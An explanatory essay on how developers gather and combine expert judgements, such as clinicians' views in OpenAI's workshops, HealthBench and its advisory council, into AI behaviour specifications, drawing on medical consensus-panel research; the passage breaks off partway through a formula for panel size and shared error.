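# Reaching agreement among experts on how an AI assistant should behave: methods, failures and remedies

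## What the experts are asked to agree on

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Its developer then trains it further to answer people in a particular way. Someone has to decide how it should answer, including whether it may name a likely illness or tell a tenant to stop paying rent. Developers now write down many of these decisions. In mental health, law and other fields where a bad reply can do serious harm, some developers ask clinicians, lawyers and other specialists to help with the writing, and the specialists often disagree. People in medicine and forecasting faced the same problem decades earlier and developed formal methods for helping a group of experts agree. Most of the evidence on these methods still comes from those fields and from psychology, and much less comes from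 groups writing rules for AI.

The experts work on a behaviour specification, which is a set of written rules, examples and criteria for how an assistant should act. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published a long one called the *Model Spec* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution, and *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM policy" (LLM is short for large language model).

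A rule is one statement in the specification that requires, forbids or prefers a behaviour. A case is a sample conversation for which experts judge what the assistant should do. A rubric is a list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses "decision rubrics" more loosely, to mean considerations for a model to weigh in a grey area. The panel is the group of experts whose judgements the developer collects, and the facilitator is the person who sets its agenda, runs its meetings and records its results.

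Rules also differ in how strictly they apply. OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every section of its document. No developer or user can override a "root" rule, but context alone can override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Two clinicians can therefore accept the same sentence and still disagree about whether it is an absolute requirement or a sensible default.

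The example from here on is a rule that an invented panel of nine clinicians is considering: "In every reply to a user in distress, the assistant says that it is an AI and not a professional."

### The forms of expert input

Experts can shape a specification by classifying conversations as well as by writing rules. Between January and April 2024, Feng and colleagues observed 19 workshops that OpenAI ran with outside researchers, in which nine mental-health experts had two main tasks. In the earlier weeks, the experts sorted sample user messages into a taxonomy, a set of labelled types of conversation, and argued over which labels to merge or split. Later they drafted rules, voted on them and combined overlapping ones.

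A taxonomy decides where a rule applies. Until the clinicians agree on which messages count as distress, the disclosure rule could cover anything from a bad mood about an exam to a suicidal crisis. Some taxonomies contain more than labels. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, a trade-press summary from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes OpenAI's taxonomies as detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations and to ideal and undesired behaviour in them.

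Experts may also write or edit an ideal answer for a case. This conveys tone and order, which rules convey badly, but readers have to guess which features of the answer matter. It is also slow, and one workshop member thought that noting what was right or wrong in a reply would be a better use of the time than writing a perfect one. A rubric removes some of the guesswork by splitting the ideal into points that a grader can check separately. Ratings require the least writing, since the expert only reads a reply and gives it a number, or picks the better of two. They are quick to collect but hard to interpret because the expert gives no reason for a low number.

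### How the input reaches the model

The quickest way to apply the rules to a model is for the developer to put them in the system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message. This doesn't change the model's training, so the rules affect its answers only while the text is there. Feng and colleagues built a drafting tool that works this way. Whenever a group of experts changed its draft, a Llama 3.3 model (an openly available model from Meta) could answer the sample cases again under the new wording. A model used this way to show experts a draft's effects is a test model. The clinicians in the 2024 workshops had no test model until the final weeks. When they wrote a rule against playing down a user's feelings, they could not check how it changed the model's replies.

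Specifications also guide human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same message and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In this method, a rule affects the assistant only through the raters' interpretation of it. If one rater thinks "I'm just a chatbot" satisfies the disclosure rule and another insists on the words "not a professional", the training data will contain both interpretations.

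A rubric can supply the reward more directly. The model writes an answer, a grader (usually another model) checks each criterion, the points add up to a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a rubric gives five points for including a crisis line, five for acknowledging what the user has said and two for stating that the assistant is an AI. A reply with that statement scores two points more than an otherwise identical reply without it, whether in the first turn of the conversation or the twentieth. Training will therefore favour repeating the statement unless another criterion deducts points for repetition. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a related method in which a model judges answers against general written principles, and its judgements provide the reward.

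Some evidence suggests that the experts' share of this work matters. *ClinAlign* (2026), a study of medical AI, compared training on draft rubrics with training on rubrics that physicians had edited. The edited rubrics gave better results, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. The paper attributes the improvement to edits that removed ambiguity and repaired badly specified criteria. That is plausible, though a benchmark built on doctors' criteria will tend to favour a model that learned from doctors' criteria. This concern is reduced by the large gains that the edited rubrics also brought on Arena-Hard-v2, a general test of chat ability.

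Writing a rubric for every case takes a lot of work. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reduces that work by using a set of reusable criteria that capture what recurs across cases. Models trained on these criteria performed about as well as models trained on human-written rubrics for individual cases, and the criteria can also go into the prompt as instructions. If the result holds up, a panel could work on a limited number of general criteria instead of a separate list for each conversation. However, a mistake in a general criterion affects every case where it is applied.

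Expert input can also be used to test a model before release. The developer runs the new model on a set of cases, and clinicians or a grader model mark each reply against the specification. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports an estimated 65 to 80 per cent drop in the rate of replies that fall short of the company's taxonomies across a range of mental-health topics, with improvements in both independent clinicians' grading and automated tests. The estimate measures compliance with the taxonomies, so it would also improve if the model followed a harmful rule more closely because the experts had agreed on it.

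### The example rule, for and against

In one of the panel's cases, a man who has lost his job has been writing to the assistant for an hour. His messages have grown shorter, and in the latest he says that he cannot see the point of tomorrow.

Supporters of the disclosure rule worry about how convincing the assistant is. It answers at once and sounds like a kind therapist, so a tired and frightened person may come to treat it as one and put off calling someone who could assess him properly. By then, a notice at the start of the conversation may be an hour old, but a notice in every reply will be in front of him whichever message he acts on. The rule also means the assistant does not have to judge when a user has begun to forget what he is talking to, which it might get wrong. Compliance is easier to check than with a rule like "be supportive", because anyone can see whether a reply contains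 the notice.

Opponents object that a man has just said the hardest thing he has to say, and the reply uses one of its few sentences to tell him what the assistant is not. He may take it as a rebuff. One group of clinicians in the study by Feng and colleagues wanted crisis resources given "succinctly and without much additional text", and a compulsory disclaimer is additional text. By the tenth repetition he will probably skip it, and then it won't remind him that the assistant isn't a therapist. A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. The assistant would give the disclaimer early and repeat it only if the user asks or seems to take the assistant for a therapist. Another group in the same study proposed roughly this pattern for confidentiality, with a disclosure near the start and a reminder when a risk arises.

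The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec has passages that support both sides. For sensitive topics such as medicine and law, OpenAI asks for a concise disclaimer that the assistant is not a professional, a recommendation to seek qualified help, or both. Yet in a mental-health example, OpenAI classes a reply to a suicidal user that opens with "I am not a therapist" as a violation. The two passages are compatible, since a recommendation alone can satisfy the first requirement. The reply is also curt and does not acknowledge the user's feelings, so it is unclear how much of the fault lies in the disclaimer.

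### Three questions inside one vote

A clinician who votes for the rule may be judging whether the repeated sentence makes harm less likely, whether the standards of her profession call for it, or whether an assistant should use it. Panels easily mix these questions because one ballot covers all three.

The question about harm has an answer whether or not the panel finds it. In principle, a trial could compare users who see the sentence in every reply with users who see it once. Agreement among the panel is evidence of the answer, for a reason the French mathematician Condorcet set out in 1785. If nine people each have a 65 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 83 per cent of the time. If all nine took their view from the same lecturer, their errors are not independent, and nine votes provide little more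 evidence than one. The members must also be right more than half the time on such questions, and clinical experience with patients may or may not carry over to people typing to a machine.

Agreement about the profession's standard is more direct evidence, because a standard consists partly of what competent members accept from one another. This agreement can be checked against codes of ethics and licensing law. However, a panel can speak only for its own profession, and usually only as practiced in one country. For example, 20 of the 22 experts who tried Feng and colleagues' tool were based in the United States.

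Lawyers in that study showed why a group could agree on what a lawyer must do and still disagree on what an assistant should do. The researchers had given each group a starting guideline that its rules should draw on real professional practice. One lawyer proposed removing it, arguing that the rules of professional responsibility apply only to lawyers. Another pointed out that if those rules did apply to the model, it could not even begin to suggest answers.

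On that last question, a panel's agreement is closer to a decision. The panel has to judge how much irritation to many users is acceptable for the sake of a warning that a few of them need, and how far a developer may protect adults who have not asked for protection. OpenAI holds that such choices often have no single morally correct answer on which everyone can agree, and that intelligence alone is not enough to settle the trade-off. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would object that considered agreement is some evidence about those facts too. Even if they are right, clinical training gives no obvious advantage in weighing one user's comfort against another's safety. Clinicians do know better than most people how each choice could harm a person in distress. But their final judgment has authority mainly because someone gave them the job of deciding, and a different group with the same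 facts could decide otherwise without having made a mistake.

Separating the questions also lets a facilitator tell whether evidence could resolve a disagreement. If a good trial finds that the disclosure rule does the opposite of preventing harm, a member who backed it to prevent harm should change her vote, but the result gives no such reason to a member who backed it because he thinks people deserve a constant reminder of what they are talking to.

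### What counts as agreement

"Consensus" can mean several things. Unanimity means that all nine clinicians support the rule, and a majority means that at least five do. Under consent, the rule passes if no one objects, so it could pass with three strong supporters and six members who merely accept it, but a single firm objection would block a rule that the other eight strongly support. To avoid confusing these meanings, a panel needs to set a consensus threshold in advance, which is the level of agreement at which a rule counts as agreed. Consensus then means only that the panel reached its threshold.

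Statistical agreement, or inter-rater reliability, measures how consistently different experts rate the same items, usually with a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by one minus the chance agreement. Two clinicians who each approve 80 per cent of replies would match on 68 per cent of them by chance. If they actually match on 80 per cent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. When two members of Feng and colleagues' team judged whether the experts' rules were new, their initial kappa was 0.41, and the team attributed most of the disagreement to different interpretations of "novelty". High reliability means that raters apply a standard similarly, which they can do even when they all disapprove of a rule.

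Three formal methods for reaching agreement recur in this field. In the Delphi method, members answer a questionnaire anonymously in rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own without knowing who holds which view. The nominal group technique is a structured meeting in which members write silently, take turns sharing what they wrote, clarify it and then vote in private. This order gives quiet members the same chance to contribute as talkative ones. In the RAND/UCLA method, members rate each item privately on a scale from 1 to 9, discuss the ratings in a moderated meeting and rate again in private. A formal test then identifies the items on which members still disagree.

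These methods exist because ordinary discussion goes wrong in familiar ways. Dominance is influence on the group's result that comes from status, confidence or talking time rather than better reasons. Anchoring is the pull of a first number, draft or opinion on later judgements. The psychologist Irving Janis called it groupthink when a cohesive group suppresses doubt to stay united. Any of these can produce apparent consensus, which is recorded agreement that the members' private judgements do not support.

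During a discussion, it is hard to tell whether a consensus is real. Feng and colleagues noticed that their participants tended to agree and rarely challenged one another directly, and suggested that people working with new collaborators may have wanted to seem diplomatic. The participants may also have really agreed. Each group later rated another group's rules, not its own, so the results fit either explanation.

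## Where expert agreement enters the specification and who has the last word

Even if all nine clinicians sincerely agree on the disclosure rule, their agreement may not affect what users experience. If the developer asked only for advice, it can still release an assistant that behaves differently. The developer therefore has to decide how much authority the panel has before anyone chooses its members or starts drafting, and it has at least five options.

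The panel may advise, leaving the decision to the developer. It may draft, in which case everyone else debates the clinicians' text and the developer can still change it. It may validate, reviewing what the developer has already written. It may rate, marking sample replies as acceptable or not. Or it may hold a veto over a rule or even a release, in which case everyone needs to know beforehand whether one objection is enough to block it. The same nine people can hold several of these powers at once. They could draft the disclosure rule and rate replies written under it, but have no say in whether it reaches the public.

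Confusion about who has the last word can change how people vote. A clinician who believes the vote is binding has reason to hold out over the words "every reply". If she thinks she is one adviser among many, she may accept the same words and assume that someone at the company will fix them.

The developer has good reasons to keep the final decision. If users' families sue, they will sue the developer. It also sees conflicts that a mental-health panel may miss, such as a disclosure rule that would spoil the bedtime story a sad user asked for. Giving the nine panel members a veto would not make the result more representative of users, since the developer picked them. But the developer earns money from the product, and the advice it most needs may be the most expensive to follow. One compromise is to let the developer overrule the panel as long as it publishes the panel's position and its own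 reasons for rejecting it.

### Drafting: the OpenAI workshops of 2024

The workshops that Feng and colleagues observed gave experts an unusually large part in the writing. The nine experts were all in the United States. Four held a PhD in clinical psychology, four a professional doctorate in the subject and one a master's degree. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid them. The organisers held 19 video sessions over 15 weeks, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. They invited all nine experts to every session, but scheduling conflicts reduced attendance at some. OpenAI or one of its collaborators set every agenda.

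The rule-writing mostly came after the taxonomy work, though some sessions included both. The clinicians reviewed proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet and could suggest changes to one another's wording.

The members had no test model until the final weeks, so they were mostly voting on predictions of how a rule would change the model's behavior. One member pointed out that a rule that sounded good might have an unforeseen effect. The members had internet access throughout and could have pasted a draft rule into a public chatbot, but the researchers never saw anyone do so. The researchers suggest that the members were too busy with the session's tasks or did not know how to set a system prompt.

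Wording also took a lot of time. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same workshops, quotes a clinician who found that phrasing the headings for groups of rules "was taking up the bulk of our time". The facilitators thought that a language model could polish much of the wording afterwards if the experts had supplied enough of the substance. That would save expensive hours, but it is hard to tell which edits leave the meaning unchanged. If someone tidies "in every reply" into "where appropriate", the disclosure rule becomes the narrower one that its opponents wanted. A panel that leaves the wording to others needs to see the text again before the developer uses it.

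Discussion improved when the clinicians had specific cases to consider. After reading a conversation in which a user mentioned dark thoughts, one clinician said the assistant should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. Another proposed asking the user to rate their safety from zero to ten, in case they could not reach a professional quickly. A third wanted the assistant to ask what the user could afford to pay for therapy and base its referral on the answer, which a panel from a country with free treatment might not have suggested. The clinicians could also see from the cases which problems recurred, and one member judged that a new rule was needed when she kept seeing the same mistake.

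The group's speed in settling disagreements is harder to interpret. The 2026 paper reports that the clinicians resolved disagreements quickly and drafted statements with broad consensus. The 2024 paper reports more cautiously that live discussion resolved "some disagreements", such as what a user had meant by a message, and that others may not be resolved the same way. A second reader can often settle what a message means in a minute or two, but that gives little reason to expect a quick answer on whether to interrupt a suicidal man with a disclaimer.

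All nine told the researchers that working together live was enjoyable and productive. They may well have been right, but people can enjoy a meeting in which nobody presses an objection. The researchers' description of the procedure mentions voting but doesn't give the consensus threshold or the vote counts, or say whether the ballots were private. A reader can't tell a rule that all nine wanted from one that five of the six people present were willing to accept.

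The 2024 paper did not name the company or the field, so the public could not have known then that the rules concerned ChatGPT and mental health. The 2026 paper named both, and its supplement includes facilitators' guides for the sessions the researchers organised. The researchers kept their analysis separate from the company's own work. Their account of the workshops covers how a panel drafted rules and how a vote in the spreadsheet settled what the panel would propose, but it stops before OpenAI chose which rules to use.

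### Validating and rating: OpenAI's account of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process that brings in outside experts at the third of five steps. The company first defines the problem by mapping types of possible harm, then begins to measure it using test conversations, real usage and research with users. Third, it validates its approach by reviewing its definitions and policies with outside specialists in mental health and safety. It then trains the model and changes the product, and finally measures again and repeats the steps where necessary.

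By the third step the company has a draft. An expert can say that its definition of emotional reliance is too broad, but someone who starts from a finished definition is less likely to ask whether the category makes sense at all. This anchoring occurs even if the company wants criticism. Starting from a draft also has practical advantages, because a hundred busy clinicians can comment on a document more easily than they can write one, and the company knows things about its users' conversations that the clinicians don't.

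The clinicians came from what OpenAI calls its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies in clinical terms, rating the safety of replies from different models, and giving general guidance on the approach. Writing ideal replies is closer to drafting than to validation, so some clinicians may have shaped the standard as well as reviewing it. The total counts each contributor once, whether they rated replies for weeks or commented once on a plan, so it doesn't show how many people considered any particular question.

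Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 model and earlier ones. They found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations, 42 per cent fewer where the user seemed emotionally reliant on the assistant, and 52 per cent fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Because these figures come from clinicians' own judgments of the replies, they are better evidence of expert approval than the number of people the company consulted.

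The raters agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, before any correction for chance, and OpenAI describes this reliability as "fair". It deserves credit for publishing the figure, since many announcements of expert involvement give the impression that the experts all agreed. Still, roughly one judgement in four required a choice between two clinicians. OpenAI writes that measuring the variation helps it to see where professional opinions differ and to align the model with "sound clinical judgment", but it doesn't explain how it decides which of two conflicting judgements is sound. It could take a majority, ask a senior clinician, drop the reply from the data or let its own staff choose, and who has the last word depends on which method it uses.

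### Agreement as an entry test: HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI's HealthBench uses agreement among physicians to decide where some of its grading criteria apply. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Most of the grading criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 of them, the consensus criteria, recur across many. A consensus criterion counts towards the score in a conversation only if a majority of the physicians who considered it agreed that it was appropriate there. Of the 5,000 conversations, 3,671 had at least one consensus criterion.

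Under this procedure, a criterion counts only if enough physicians agree on it, but the threshold is modest. A chart from OpenAI labels the set "Validated by 2+ physicians", so for some criteria the consensus may consist of two people.

Experts who agree that a criterion belongs in a conversation can still disagree about whether a reply meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians marked replies as meeting or not meeting the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians marked each pairing of a reply with a criterion, and in 22.5 per cent of pairings the physicians did not all agree. Disagreement ranged from 19.2 per cent for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0 per cent for criteria about asking the user for missing information.

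Most of the variation in marks depended on the particular reply rather than on a few harsh markers. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 per cent of it, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. The same could easily happen with the disclosure rule. All nine clinicians might agree that "tells the user it is an AI" belongs in the rubric for the man who has lost his job, then split over a reply that includes "I can't sit with you the way a person could". Some would count that as telling him, and others would want the letters "AI".

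In routine use of HealthBench, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades each reply against criteria set by physicians. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as the physicians' grades agreed with one another. Using a model as the grader is probably unavoidable with thousands of conversations, but it means that physicians who approved a criterion have not approved the scores based on it.

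Models also meet the consensus criteria easily. In OpenAI's chart of seven of its models, scores range from 32.0 to 67.2 per cent on the full benchmark and from 88.7 to 96.5 per cent on the consensus set. This is probably because requiring agreement removes the contested parts of medicine and leaves advice that almost any competent doctor would give, which models have mostly learned. Such criteria make a good minimum safety standard, because failing one is hard to excuse. But a developer that reports only the consensus score will learn little about how its assistant behaves on matters where experts differ, such as the disclosure rule.

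In 2026 OpenAI followed this with *HealthBench Professional*, which tests how well models help clinicians at work. The company selected 525 of 15,079 conversations for their quality, how well they represented clinicians' work and how difficult they were for its newest models. Three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated the rubric for each conversation over three phases. This procedure is more demanding than asking two people whether a criterion fits. But adjudication produces a single text whether the last objector was persuaded or outranked, so readers can't tell from the finished rubric how much the physicians disagreed.

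*MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark, reports that physicians' answers scored 0.437, while ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product, scored 0.590. The physicians' score gives some idea of the gap between an adjudicated rubric and ordinary practice. Perhaps the rubrics require more than a working doctor would bother to write down. *MDIA* also warns of possible conflicts of interest when a company that issues a benchmark sells models as well. Physicians adjudicated every rubric, but OpenAI chose the conversations, and the choice of conversations can favour one model even if the grading is perfectly fair.

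*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, all curated by physicians. Its main score gives a reply no credit unless it meets at least ten of the 30, and physicians' judgements also guided the choice of that cut-off. On HealthBench, by contrast, a reply can earn points for whatever it gets right. Physicians can therefore influence the cut-off as well as the criteria, and the cut-off may matter more for a user in danger. A reply that acknowledges the user's feelings well but omits the crisis line should probably not pass just because it earned enough points elsewhere.

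### Advising: the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI has made clear that its best-known panel is advisory. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced a council of specialists in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction, who would advise on product, research and policy decisions while OpenAI remained accountable for its choices. The following month, it introduced the members in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) and repeated the condition: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

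OpenAI gave its parental controls as an example. It had consulted individual members about which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. That effect is specific and believable, but it doesn't show that the members agreed with one another, because OpenAI was describing separate conversations with individuals.

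A harder test for OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors was "adult mode", a planned setting that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the setting in October 2025, within hours of the council's introduction. The *Journal* reported that the members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, arguing that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence on the chatbot and that minors would find ways in. OpenAI had already told them that it meant to go ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives the same account and puts the council at eight members, but both articles rely on the *Journal*'s reporting, so they do not confirm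 it independently.

If the report is accurate, the council met the strictest threshold for consensus, yet its agreement was not binding, which is consistent with the terms OpenAI had published. The company's position is also defensible in principle. Altman wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and specialists in well-being have no special right to decide what adults may read. But the council's objections were partly factual. A company can measure whether minors would get in, and OpenAI's age-detection system had at times reportedly classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. A developer can reasonably set aside its advisers' view of adult freedom, but it should still answer them on the error rate.

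In March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode and then put it on hold indefinitely. Android Authority reported that the company confirmed the hold to the *Financial Times* and said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That reason resembles the council's argument about dependence. But The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also reports that engineers could not reliably keep illegal scenarios out of the model's output, some staff doubted that the feature suited the company's mission, and some investors saw little profit for the risk. It suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. Given these other pressures, the match between the council's advice and the outcome is weak evidence that the advice caused it.

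Later announcements credit experts with less dramatic contributions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to a later one. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the Global Physician Network "helped inform decisions" about when the model should create a note, how much earlier context matters and how long the assistant should consider it. These questions are precise enough for a panel to vote on, but OpenAI does not report the experts' answers or whether they agreed. FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) lists the council, the network and the American Psychological Association among the contributors to a feature that can alert a person the user has chosen when a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. A trained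 reviewer checks every alert before it goes out, and the message includes no transcript. Either safeguard might have been an expert's idea, or the company might have planned both from the start.

### Telling consensus from consultation

Experts are consulted when they give their views, but a panel reaches consensus, as defined earlier, only when its agreement meets a threshold set in advance. The table applies this distinction to the main cases.

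| Case | What the experts did | How they agreed | What is public | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workshops, 2024 | Built taxonomies, drafted rules and voted on them | Live discussion and votes, with no stated threshold | Two research papers with quotations and a description of the method | The panel on its proposals; the papers leave adoption open |
| ChatGPT mental-health update, October 2025 | Reviewed OpenAI's definitions, wrote ideal replies, rated replies | Separate ratings that matched 71–77% of the time | Headcount, tasks, results and agreement range | OpenAI, by a method it does not describe |
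| HealthBench consensus criteria, 2025 | Judged which criteria suited which conversations | A majority, with at least two physicians in favour | Criteria, conversations and physicians' marks | Physicians on the criteria; a grader model on each reply |
| HealthBench Professional, 2026 | Wrote and adjudicated rubrics | Three or more physicians, over three phases | An open benchmark of 525 tasks | Physicians on the rubrics; OpenAI on the choice of tasks |
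| Expert Council, from 2025 | Advised on products and policy | Reportedly unanimous on adult mode | Members' names and the council's advisory role | OpenAI |
| Safety summaries, May 2026 | Informed decisions on when to create notes and how long to use them | Not stated | The topics of the advice | Not stated |

Only the HealthBench consensus criteria come with a public rule for how much agreement was enough. Experts may have largely agreed in the other cases too, and there is nothing wrong with a panel that only advises. But a company that puts "170 experts" beside a rule can mislead readers into thinking that all 170 endorsed it.

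To prevent that, a public account has to supply a few facts that any facilitator would have to hand:

- what authority the panel had, and whether its members knew this before they began
- who set the agenda and wrote the first draft
- how many experts judged the rule in question, as opposed to the project as a whole
- the consensus threshold, when the developer or panel set it, and whether members voted in private
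- the result for each rule, with the main reasons of those who voted against it
- what the developer changed afterwards, and why
- whether the rule went into a prompt, training or a test

For the invented panel, this would fit in a paragraph. Nine clinicians drafted the disclosure rule, knowing the developer could overrule them. They had set a threshold of seven votes, and the rule failed with six in a private ballot. The three opponents thought repeating the disclosure would feel like a rebuff to someone in crisis. The developer decided on its own authority to include a notice in the first reply only, and put this rule in the system prompt while it tested the effect. A reader of that paragraph would know that the clinicians had not agreed on the rule now in use, and whom to ask about it.

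## Choosing the panel

In the invented panel's ballot, the disclosure rule got six votes, one short of the seven it needed. If the developer had invited one more supporter in place of an opponent, the rule would have passed without anyone changing their mind. Whoever chooses the members can therefore affect the result, even unintentionally. Medical researchers have measured the effect of membership by giving the same questions to different panels.

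### Specialty and school of thought

Much of this work uses the RAND/UCLA method, designed to measure how often doctors perform a procedure unnecessarily or fail to perform one that a patient needs. Panelists read hundreds of short patient descriptions and rate the procedure for each patient from 1 (its harms would greatly outweigh its benefits) to 9 (the reverse).

*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel consisted only of chiropractors, and the other mixed chiropractors with medical doctors. Both panels rated manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely to approve it.

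Heart specialists show the same tendency. Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, asked 13 surgeons and cardiologists to rate two treatments for narrowed heart arteries across 842 patient descriptions. Surgeons perform one of them, bypass surgery, and cardiologists perform the other, angioplasty, which widens the artery from inside. Depending on the patient's condition, surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than cardiologists did, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher.

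The closest evidence to the example panel comes from *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), in which 346 English clinicians in 20 groups rated mental-health treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain. In the first private ratings, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental-health professionals did. A gap of that size could change how a treatment is classified, because a median of 6 means "uncertain" and 7 means "appropriate".

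But the researchers drew their mental-health professionals from two lists, one of them from the British Association of Behavioural and Cognitive Psychotherapists, whose members predictably thought well of cognitive behavioural therapy. A list from a psychoanalytic society might have produced a different gap, although the researchers would still have labelled its members "mental health professionals".

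A recruiter has to look beyond job titles, since even three psychiatrists may have different clinical outlooks. A cognitive therapist may regard the sentence repeated under the disclosure rule as a harmless fact, while a psychodynamic therapist, who works with what patients feel towards the person listening, may think it interrupts at the worst moment. These are guesses about tendencies, so the recruiter should ask candidates how they work. All nine experts in the OpenAI workshops had trained in clinical psychology, so the workshops lacked most of this variety.

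The definition of an expert also excludes people. Feng and colleagues required at least two years of work with clients and an advanced degree, finished or in progress, and they acknowledged that this definition was narrow. A doctoral student with two years of practice would qualify, but someone who had answered a crisis line for a decade without a degree would not.

Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced*, reviewed 22 studies of differences between members and 30 of differences between groups. Specialty was the only characteristic for which they found much general evidence of an effect, and they recommended mixed groups because these can consider more opinions. Including more opinions makes it harder to mistake one profession's habits for the view of experts in general, though it doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer.

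Some organisers worry that a mixed panel will never agree. *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care*, a consensus study on surgical care, repeats that warning but notes that variety can make the result more acceptable. However, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, found no significant difference in the spread of ratings between mixed groups and groups of general practitioners alone. The members of these groups all worked in England, and a panel that adds lawyers and users may find it harder to agree.

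Nationality has had less effect than specialty. Hutchings and Raine found no clear pattern, and in the heart study only the Spanish members differed, rating angioplasty higher in three of four conditions. That may not hold for an assistant's replies. Arteries vary little between countries, but whether it is useful to advise someone to see a therapist this week depends on what local services offer and cost. A developer that releases one assistant worldwide needs members who know those differences, or it should limit the rule to the countries its panel knows.

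### Whether a second panel would agree

Two panels with the same mix of specialties may still reach different results. To test this, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three nine-member panels for coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart) and three for hysterectomy. They chose members at random within each specialty from experts nominated by medical societies. The three panels for each procedure rated the same cases independently.

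| What the panels judged | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

When few cases fall into a category, panels will agree on most cases by chance, so agreement of 95 per cent can accompany a kappa of 0.52, which is only moderate. When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of operations that counted as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, so the choice of panel could double it. The share that counted as necessary varied by only 20 per cent. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that such criteria can help to compare populations but should not by themselves direct an individual patient's care.

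*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) suggests that panels are most reproducible when they can reason from solid scientific evidence. If so, panels' judgments of the disclosure rule will probably be less reproducible, because its supporters and opponents mostly rely on predictions. The study gives this idea only limited support. Agreement was lower on hysterectomy, but after correction for chance, agreement on inappropriate use was almost the same for the two procedures.

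A developer can check its own panel in the same way. The protocol in *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care* includes two panels from the start and compares their results. For an AI specification, a second panel could rate only the rules that would do the most damage if wrong. If one group wants the notice in every reply and a similar group rejects it, the first vote depended heavily on who was present.

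### Size and shared error

A larger panel reduces the influence of any one member, but it helps less when members make the same mistakes. Suppose nine clinicians each estimate how many distressed users will stop writing after a disclaimer. Part of their error will be shared, perhaps because all nine know only people who chose to come to a clinic. Adding more clinicians of the same kind averages out their individual errors but not the shared one.

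The correlation between two experts' errors, ρ, measures this overlap. At 0, one expert's error says nothing about the other's, and at 1 the errors match perfectly. If each of n experts has an error variance of σ², the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent experts has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

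m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

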